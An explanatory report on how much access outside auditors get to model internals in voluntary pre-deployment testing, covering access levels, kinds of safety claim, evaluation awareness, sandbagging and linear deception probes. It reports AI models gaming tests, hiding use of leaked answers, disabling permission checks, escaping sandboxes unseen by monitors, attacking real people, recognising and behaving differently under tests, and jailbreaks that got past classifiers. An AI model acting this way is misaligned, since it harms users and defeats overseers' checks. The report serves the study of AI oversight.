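# Auditor access to internal model evidence in voluntary pre-deployment AI testing

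## Voluntary testing before release and the evidence inside a model

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it. Developers do most of this themselves, but the largest ones also let outside auditors test their models. These auditors are government institutes, mainly in Britain and the United States, and a few private organisations. They work mainly under voluntary agreements with developers, and nearly everything they learn comes from what a model writes and does. In most cases, only the developer can examine the computation that produces this behaviour.

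In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu proposed in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that developers add "mechanistic-evidence classes" to their existing agreements, which would require no new laws or institutions. These classes are narrow kinds of evidence from inside the model, each tied to a particular safety claim. Their main reason is that a model that hides a trait during testing leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it. The size of this change would depend on what auditors already receive.

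### Who tests, and on what footing

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began building its testing team in November 2023, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they could affect society, whether they could act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards were. Automated tests took a few days, while expert attacks on a model and studies with human volunteers could take several weeks. The institute did not offer to certify models because it thought the science was too young for an independent evaluation to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

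Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most documents still call it CAISI.

In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements with developers. These memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.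 By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

The 2026 announcement is more specific about access than the 2024 one. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge of chemistry if it refuses every question about nerve agents, and a user who later gets around the refusals will get that knowledge. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

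NIST did not publish the agreements with either announcement. Neither announcement specifies the length of the testing period, the rules on publication, or any duty for developers to act on findings (the 2026 announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements"). Neither mentions weights, activations, or any other model internals, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI ever receives them.

The American arrangements have since become less transparent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to the most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the text was still unpublished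 on 10 September. The Next Web reported that the cyber capability tests are classified, as is the threshold that determines which models the order covers. The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That exclusion matters less for internal evidence than for other purposes, since anyone can inspect a model whose weights are free to download.

CAISI has also been publishing fewer results. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of the British institute's), and that officials had asked its staff to report informally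 to a White House office. However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June.

The same page sets out the centre's mandate, which bears on what evidence it would think to ask for. In evaluations under its voluntary agreements, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page mentions backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" only in the item on adversaries' systems. Behavioural testing is weakest at detecting hidden traits, and the centre's stated interest in such traits mainly concerns foreign models.

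Britain's agreements are no firmer in law. In December 2025 the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* committed the company to deeper work with UK AISI, and Google DeepMind (2025) promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas. Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* notes that the memorandum is not legally binding. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of partners and reportedly did not let UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also mentioned temporary American export restrictions in June, which had barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models, and cited British officials' worry about a wider protectionist shift. The institute could still test such a model later, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps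 Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* observes that it would have missed the period before launch when the developer can still change the safeguards.

Private auditors depend even more on developers' goodwill. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can finish by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developer or user did not give it. FAR.AI attacks the safeguards around models to find where they fail. The Associated Press noted that a developer can limit what these organisations receive or stop working with them. In the autumn of 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than before and embedded some outside auditors in their companies.

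### What lies inside a model

Suppose an auditor types this question into a chat model: "How do I open a locked door without the key?"

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two jobs. It brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list at "key" comes to reflect "locked" and "without", and it then transforms each list separately. In the usual design a layer adds its result to what came in:

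new list = old list + layer's calculation

The weights are the numbers that determine the layer's calculation. A large model has billions of them or more. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever anyone types. The activations are the lists of numbers that pass through the layers. The model computes them afresh for each input, so they change if the auditor changes "door" to "safe".

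After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into output probabilities. The probability of a token is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. If the token "You" scores one point higher than the token "I", it is about 2.7 times as likely to come next. Here "You" would probably open a helpful answer ("You could call a locksmith") and "I" a refusal ("I can't help with that"). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. An auditor who sees the probabilities as well as the finished answer learns that the model helped but that a refusal was a fairly close second.

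Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the unedited text is called the raw chain of thought. In the locked door example, it might include reasoning about whether the person is locked out or a burglar. Developers often show users only a summary of this text, or none of it.

Gradients are another set of numbers, computed on request. An auditor picks a quantity, such as the score of "I" minus the score of "You". The gradient gives, for every weight and activation, how fast that quantity would change if that weight or activation increased slightly. Developers use gradients to train a model. An attacker, or an auditor acting as one, can use them to find a change in wording that makes the model help instead of refuse, which is much quicker than trying phrasings one by one.

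A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. An auditor with one checkpoint from before safety training and one from after can ask both the same question. If the earlier copy almost never refuses and the later one often does, the refusals probably came from the training in between. Comparing the two copies' activations may also show where in the model the change happened.

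Behavioural evidence is everything the auditor can gather from the model's outputs and actions, such as the answer about the door, the refusal rate over a thousand similar questions, or the commands an agent runs on a computer. Mechanistic evidence comes from the model's internal computation, such as a pattern in the activations at "key", or the effect on the answer when someone alters that pattern. The raw chain of thought is also behavioural evidence because it is text the model wrote, even though developers keep it secret and it reads like a view into the model's mind. It can leave out whatever actually drove the answer.

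### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Most of the terms for degrees of access in AI auditing come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The paper took three from software and security testing and added two.

With black-box access, an auditor can only write inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as output probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. A further term, "de facto white-box" access, means that an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. Another, "outside-the-box" access, covers what surrounds the model: documents, source code, training data, deployment details, the developer's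 own test results and technical help from its staff.

A table in the same paper lists the level of access each technique needs. Probability-guided attacks need grey-box access. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms need more, but de facto white-box access is enough for all of them. Of the items listed, only copying the weights requires full white-box access. This may be the paper's most useful result for anyone drafting an agreement, because developers who worry about theft mostly worry about the weights being copied.

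Casper and colleagues make several arguments against limiting auditors to black-box access, which lets them see only a system's inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and such guesses have missed jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off). Auditors with only this access also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so they cannot tell which of them refused a question. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Google argued in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, that auditing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point when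 the dispute is only about how well a model performs, but its argument is much weaker when the dispute is about why the model produced a particular output.

Later authors have used the same terms but drawn the boundaries between them differently. Seth and Sankarapu present their scale as the one from the 2024 paper, but the two differ in several places.

| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Seth and Sankarapu |
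|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Black-box | Behavioural |
| Activations | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Gradients | White-box | Grey-box |
| Weights | White-box | White-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | White-box (a summary counts as outside-the-box) |
| Documentation | Outside-the-box | Outside-the-box |

Seth and Sankarapu also rank every kind of access on one scale, with outside-the-box access as the second level and "state-embedded" verification, which a government carries out under statutory powers, at the top. Casper and colleagues treat outside-the-box access separately from how far an auditor can see into the model. Their older scheme seems better here, because an auditor can have every internal document and no activations, or the reverse, and neither case fits well on a single scale. In practice, "grey-box access" could mean output probabilities or gradients, so an agreement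 has to list the specific items it covers.

### What auditors have received

Seth and Sankarapu summarise the usual position of four auditors. The last column is their view of what each could add.

| Auditor | Main evidence | Usual access | Possible mechanistic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests of capability and agents, expert attacks; more than 30 models in 2024–2025 | Behavioural, with voluntary grey-box access for some models | Internal tests that others can reproduce, tied to specific claims |
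| METR | Length of tasks that agents complete | Behavioural, under non-disclosure agreements | Evidence that a capability, or its absence, has an internal counterpart |
| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming and deception | Behavioural, with extra documentation | Internal detectors of deception, checked on fresh examples |
| FAR.AI | Attacks on layers of safeguards | Behavioural, with some targeted deeper access | Which internal mechanism failed when a safeguard broke |

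Seth and Sankarapu think each organisation produces the kind of evidence that its access allows, so they do not mean the last column as criticism. They coded access conservatively, counting what auditors could routinely get under agreements from 2024 and 2025 and leaving out one-off arrangements.

The table is accurate for UK AISI, though it understates how much the institute receives other than access to the model's internals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave both government bodies: versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected; "helpful-only" variants, which comply where the released model would refuse; early prototypes of safeguards; documents on how the safeguards work and where they had failed; and live scores from the classifiers that try to detect jailbreaks. OpenAI also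 gave UK AISI helpful-only variants and safeguard prototypes, along with its internal policy guidance on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for it. AISI confirmed that both companies had supplied non-public tooling and details of their safeguards.

This access addresses one of the complaints about black-box testing, because the testers could study the filter and the model separately. It also proved useful. According to Anthropic, testers found that a false note claiming human review had taken place could get a request past an early classifier. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, by encoding exchanges so that the filters missed them, and the company restructured its safeguards in response. But the scores came from the classifiers, and Anthropic's list includes no activations, gradients or weights from the Claude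 models that the classifiers protect.

UK AISI had asked for one thing that does reach further. Its early account names access to a fine-tuning interface among the needs of a good evaluation, together with helpful-only models, switchable safeguards and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning with the techniques that need at least de facto white-box access. A developer can offer it through an interface without showing the auditor a single weight, so this sort of access is less exotic than the label suggests. (The institute also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, since auditors have secrets to protect too.)

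Later work has made only METR's row out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each also shared a wide range of non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. In the terms used in 2024, METR had unusually rich behavioural access and a good deal of outside-the-box access, well beyond "behavioural, under non-disclosure agreements". METR considered the exercise more open than its earlier engagements with companies.

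The pilot examined companies during a four-week window, regardless of what they were about to release, so it was not strictly pre-deployment testing. METR designed it to be repeated periodically. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

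The terms were better than METR was used to, but had some large gaps. Unlike with some earlier reports, the companies had no right to approve the public report. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could have that information redacted or anonymized. METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that, because it needed good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment.

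Even so, none of the evidence METR lists as coming from every company is mechanistic. On motive, the part of the assessment closest to the question of hidden objectives, METR had reasoning text, test results, a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic and what the companies told it. The table is out of date on how much METR can learn about a company and about a model's written reasoning. But METR's pilot gives no reason to revise it on Seth and Sankarapu's narrower concern, whether auditors routinely report reproducible evidence from a model's activations.

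## Stating the safety claim and finding what could refute it

An auditor cannot test "the model is safe" because it doesn't specify what result would refute it. A testable claim specifies the model version, the setting, the property, and the number or event that would count as failure. It also has to be the claim that the developer wants people to believe. Developers and governments make at least five kinds of safety claim, and a test result that settles one may provide little evidence about another.

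### Five kinds of claim

The wordings and thresholds in this table are invented.

| Kind of claim | A testable wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | The model finds a working exploit in at least 3 of 10 unfamiliar programs | Fewer successes on fresh programs, or signs that it had seen the answers |
| A capability stays below a bound | With refusals removed and expert prompting, the model solves under 20% of a set of virology tasks | Any method of prompting or fine-tuning that gets it to 20% |
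| A safeguard holds | Ten skilled attackers with 200 hours each find no prompt that unlocks most of a list of harmful requests | One such prompt |
| A bad tendency is rare | The model disables a permission check in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary coding sessions | A higher rate in a fair sample of sessions |
| A property is absent | The model has no objective that it hides from its developer | Convincing signs of one, from behaviour, internals or training data |

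Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, has examples close to all five. It states that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Claims that a capability is present are the easiest to support, since a model can't fake a success, although it can copy a solution. In 70.1% of cases where Anthropic left the solution to a coding task in the files, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user.

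Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. To support a bound like this, testers have to show that they tried hard enough to elicit the capability, and they have to account for statistical error. For the successor model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that internal use did not double the pace of its AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), objected that the estimated speedup was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model reached 2. The day after the release, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, though based on what it expected from future models. An agreement could prevent such disputes by requiring the whole interval to lie below the bound.

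The card reports that Anthropic had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The value of that result depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

An escape rate also depends on which episodes are counted. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of monitors that try to stop an AI agent before it does harm. In one of them, the monitor read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without an alert. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45% describes only the monitor, since it leaves out the episodes in which the model refused, which were 64% of the model's total. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, the rate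 for the model and monitor together is about 16% of all episodes in the weakest one.

Testing a claim that a behavior is rare requires a large sample. Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 work around safety controls, or launch helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. An auditor who finds no cases needs about 30,000 sessions (roughly 3 divided by the rate) to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the monitor catches only half of the cases, the true rate is also double the observed one.

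On hidden goals, the card reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception and that the workarounds served the user's task. Monitoring could have missed such deception, and a larger sample wouldn't rule it out if the model may be hiding something. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment.

Seth and Sankarapu would restrict their proposed pilot to claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where the auditor can check X on examples the developer has not seen. Their example is a model that refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. The rule is sensible, but it excludes claims such as "the model has no hidden objective", even though they think claims of absence are the ones that need internal evidence. An agreement would have to use a narrower claim, such as "a detector that found 95% of the objectives planted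 in practice models finds none in this one".

### Two models with the same record

Seth and Sankarapu's main argument applies most directly to hidden objectives. If a model with a hidden objective behaves well in every test, more tests of the same kind don't help distinguish it from a model without one.

Passing a test is evidence against a hidden objective only to the extent that a model with one is less likely to pass than a model without one. If both are equally likely to pass, the result should not change the auditor's belief. The 2023 essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* similarly argued that ordinary behavioural tests are trustworthy only if there is some reason, independent of such tests, to think that the model isn't gaming them.

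A behavioural test can refute an absence claim quite well, but it can't do much to establish one. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

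The same incident led to a dispute of the kind the argument predicts. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The possible explanations are better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from it. A fragile claim may well be true, but they object that people treat such claims as better supported than they are.

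### What the laws ask for

They also argue that governments now demand claims of this sort without giving anyone the access to check them. For each law, code or guideline, they use their scale of access to compare the level that the accepted evidence implicitly requires with the highest level that outside auditors routinely get under voluntary agreements. They call the difference the "audit gap" and rate it green if there is no gap, amber if contracts and secure computing could close it, and red if the necessary access isn't available to auditors at scale.

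They coded 21 instruments. Seventeen are national or international instruments that they count as later than their 2019 baseline, and four are comparators: the OECD's 2019 recommendation, a UN resolution, developers' own safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They rated sixteen amber, three red, and Singapore's AI Verify scheme part green and part amber. They gave the UN resolution no colour. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text.

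Seth and Sankarapu code each instrument in four steps. They write down the explicit requirement, infer what must be true of the model for that requirement to make sense, identify the evidence the instrument accepts, and assign an access level. The results depend mostly on the inference, which is also the weakest step. For SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, they infer that developers must be able to show the absence of hidden objectives. The statute requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to show that. Seth and Sankarapu also assign the same level of access, behaviour plus documents, to SB 53 and to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, yet colour the first red and the second amber. The difference seems to come from the claims they read into each law.

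SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, contrary to the paper's claim that it dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047. Under section 22757.15, the state's Attorney General can pursue these penalties when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. SB 53 did drop the outside audits and the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required. A developer therefore risks a fine if it misdescribes its tests, but not if it accurately describes weak ones.

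Their reading of European law also needs correcting, because Article 55 of the AI Act is more relevant than the provision they cite. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provision they cite requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it applies to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and has little to do with hidden objectives.

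Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Seth and Sankarapu code it as needing behavioural access only. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the Code's "adequate access" includes raw chain of thought, activations, gradients and logits (the raw token scores), as appropriate. But Apollo describes this as a provision for in-house evaluators, and asks governments to clarify what access outside evaluators should get. On that reading, the more concrete gap in the Code is between in-house and outside evaluators' access.

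Seth and Sankarapu distinguish their audit gap from the "expectation gap" in accounting, the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of financial statements expect. The expectation gap seems to fit these laws better, because they mostly require developers to assess and report risks, and a reader may take the report for proof.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can't save its bad behaviour for real use unless it can tell real use from a test. Evaluation awareness means recognising that it is in a test, and this is "verbalized" when the model says so in its answer or reasoning. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, and detecting that takes internal evidence. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example from Apollo, in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided against misbehaving.

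The latest published rate comes from a pre-release UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to ifeng. Earlier in 2026, the institute had found much lower rates in unprompted tests: 0% for Opus 4.6, 17% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and 21.3% for Opus 4.7. Alexa Pan collected these earlier figures in *Notes on Evaluation Awareness in Recent Anthropic System Cards*.

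The rate depends heavily on the test, so these figures should not be read as a single trend line. Pan notes that Opus 4.7's rate was below 2% in Anthropic's main behavioural audit, and suggests that UK AISI's tests may have been less realistic. An agreement should therefore require the rate on each test that supports a claim.

Other reports have similar findings but don't give comparable numbers. Anthropic reported in June that openly stated awareness was significantly higher in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also found it "much higher" in Google's model, with mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. During one test, Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

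Recognising a test does no harm if the model would behave the same way anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), calls this "evaluation invariance" and criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on how far awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. There is some evidence from an older model, OpenAI's o3. Apollo and OpenAI found that it took covert actions 13.2% of the time, and 24.2% once they removed its reasoning about being in a test.

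How often a model says it is being tested is also becoming a worse measure of how often it recognises tests. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A low rate of stated awareness may therefore mean that a model rarely recognises tests, or just that it rarely writes about them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

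Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, mainly threatens claims that a capability stays below a bound. A low score supports such a claim only if the model was not sandbagging, so the claim partly rests on an absence claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits on capability but not for "bounded catastrophic capability". Sandbagging may explain this apparent inconsistency, since a model has more reason to sandbag where a high score would have serious consequences.

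Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5.1, and its grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the transcripts were a fair sample, zero cases in 800 implies a sandbagging rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But this bound covers only sandbagging that a grader can recognise from the text. A model that deliberately chose a plausible wrong answer might look as if it didn't know the right one.

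### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how much each kind of test can add. Suppose the prior chance that a model has a hidden objective is 10%. A model that has one passes the behavioural tests 90% of the time, and a clean model always passes. The chance of a hidden objective after a pass is then:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.091

Passing the tests lowers the chance that the model has a hidden objective from 10% to 9.1%. Out of 10,000 such models, 1,000 would have hidden objectives, and 900 of these would pass, along with all 9,000 clean ones. So 900 of the 9,900 models that pass would have hidden objectives.

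Suppose auditors also run an internal test that misses 5% of hidden objectives and gives a false alarm on 1% of clean models. If its errors are independent of the behavioural tests' errors, it clears 45 of the 900 models with hidden objectives and 8,910 of the 9,000 clean models. A model it clears then has a 0.5% chance (45 in 8,955) of having a hidden objective. About 90% of its alarms (855 of 945) would be correct.

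A weak internal test lowers the chance much less. If it misses 60% of the 900, it clears 540 of them, and the chance falls only to 5.7%. So an agreement that grants internal access without requiring the test's miss rate may achieve very little.

The calculation requires the miss rate among models that have already passed the behavioural tests, but auditors will usually know only the miss rate on practice models in which researchers planted an objective. Perhaps whatever lets a model pass the behavioural tests also makes its objective hard to detect internally. If so, the two tests' errors are correlated, and the 5% doesn't apply to models that passed the behavioural tests despite having such an objective. If the internal test misses all of these models, a clear result leaves the chance at 9.2%, slightly higher than before, because false alarms have removed 90 clean models from the pool.

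If the 5% miss rate holds across all 1,000 models with hidden objectives, correlated errors can raise the chance only slightly, from 0.5% to 0.6%, even if all 50 misses fall among the 900 that passed the behavioural tests. Correlation matters more when the behavioural tests are good. If only 100 of the 1,000 passed, the chance would be about 0.06% with independent errors, but about 0.56%, ten times as high, if all 50 misses were among those 100.

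### Whether better behavioural tests could be enough

Regulators in aviation and medical devices approve products without ruling out every possible fault. Seth and Sankarapu respond to the view that good behavioural tests and a safety case from the developer could likewise give AI regulators usable limits on risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

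Behavioural tests have plenty of room to improve. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes a July 2025 UK AISI report that criticised many tests for scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 sessions, and the company lists its blind spots: most sessions were in English, coverage of very long tasks was limited, and flaws in the sandboxes could reveal to the model that it was being tested. Developers can work on all of these problems without looking inside a model.

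Enough behavioural tests can also match a good internal test. In the invented example, a model with a hidden objective passes a behavioural test 90% of the time. It would pass all of 29 independent such tests only about 5% of the time, which is the same miss rate as the good internal test.

A safety case may not need an absence claim. It can argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage, or that the controls around it would contain the damage whatever its goals are. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls address a different question from internal evidence and complement it. The question about controls will sometimes be the one that matters for a release decision.

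One reply to the aviation comparison is that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do, while frontier AI has no comparable limits yet. That reply is incomplete because aviation regulators also examine designs, materials and components, so the comparison is a better argument for internal access than against it.

A more important difference is that software, unlike an aircraft wing, can behave better because it is being inspected. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. This behavioural evidence worked because the software didn't treat an ordinary drive as a test. Auditors of AI models would need records of real use, or test sessions that a model can't distinguish from real use. The 96% figure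 suggests that some current tests are far from meeting that standard. If a model recognises 29 tests by the same clue, their errors aren't independent, and an auditor may learn little more from the model passing all of them than from it passing one.

Behavioural methods sometimes find hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted one in a model, and three of four teams uncovered it. Their sources included behavioural attacks, training data and the model's internals. However, a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

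Seth and Sankarapu say either of two findings over the next two or three years would change their minds. The first is that auditors routinely catch hidden-objective failures before release without internal evidence. The second is that internal tests do no better than well-designed behavioural ones at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. The first condition is harder to apply, because nobody can count the hidden objectives that every test missed. The second is a fair test of their position if researchers can build suitable practice models.

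A safety case can weaken gradually as a developer updates it for new models. Anthropic supports its view of alignment risk with a numbered list of claims, which it updates for each new model. According to Mowshowitz, greater capability weakened several of the claims for Mythos 5.2, but the company judged that its conclusions still had more than enough support. He broadly agreed, but worried that comparing each model only with the last would miss a series of small losses in support. An auditor can guard against this by removing the absence claim, that the model has no hidden objective, and checking whether the safety case's conclusion still follows. If it does, internal evidence is useful but not essential. If it doesn't, the case needs evidence that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the behavioural tests.

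## Evidence from reading a model's activations

A model computes its activations whether or not it writes down what they represent, so auditors can examine them for evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of behavioural tests. But activations are lists of numbers, and an auditor needs a way to connect them to lying or to recognising a test. The simplest method is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

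### Building a linear probe

Suppose an auditor wants a probe that detects lies. The auditor first collects examples, perhaps a thousand honest replies and a thousand lies, and labels each one. Someone then runs them through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, often near the middle. The probe turns each token's list of activations, *h*, into a score:

score = w·h + b

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and w·h means multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and adding up the products. The number *b* shifts every score up or down. If *h* had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with *w* = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and *b* = −0.5, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.

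Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b*, while leaving the model unchanged, so that lies score high and honest replies score low. The usual method, logistic regression, treats 1 / (1 + *e*^−score) as the probability of a lie, so a score of 1 corresponds to 73%. It picks the *w* and *b* that make the auditor's labels most probable.

The auditor also has to choose a threshold. A common method is to score ordinary, harmless chats, average the scores over the tokens of each reply, and set the threshold so that only 1% of replies exceed it. Finally, the auditor tests on examples that were not used in the fitting.

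| Step | What the auditor needs from the model | Could the developer do it on the auditor's inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples | Nothing for scripted text; sampled replies if the model has to write the lies | It can sample replies, but the auditor should label them |
| Record activations | Activations at the chosen layers and tokens | Yes |
| Fit *w* and *b* | Only the recorded activations and the labels | Yes, but it then learns the labels |
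| Set the threshold | Activations for harmless chats | Yes |
| Test on held-out examples | Activations, or just scores, for fresh examples | Yes, if the auditor keeps the labels |

None of these steps requires the auditor to hold the weights or compute gradients, so a probe needs only grey-box access. Seth and Sankarapu, however, count weights as part of the access used for the best-known probe result. Someone needs the weights to run the model, but that can be the developer. Once the auditor has fitted the probe, the developer needs only *w* and *b* and can return a single score per reply. The auditor would still want proof that the scores came from the right model.

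### A strong result and its replication

That result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025). They trained their main probe to detect whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest, using its activations on true scientific statements that followed the instruction. They left out the activations on the last few words of each statement. They trained another probe on short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

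They then tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in settings unlike the training examples, such as role-playing a liar, concealing insider trading and sandbagging on a safety test. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated chats, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

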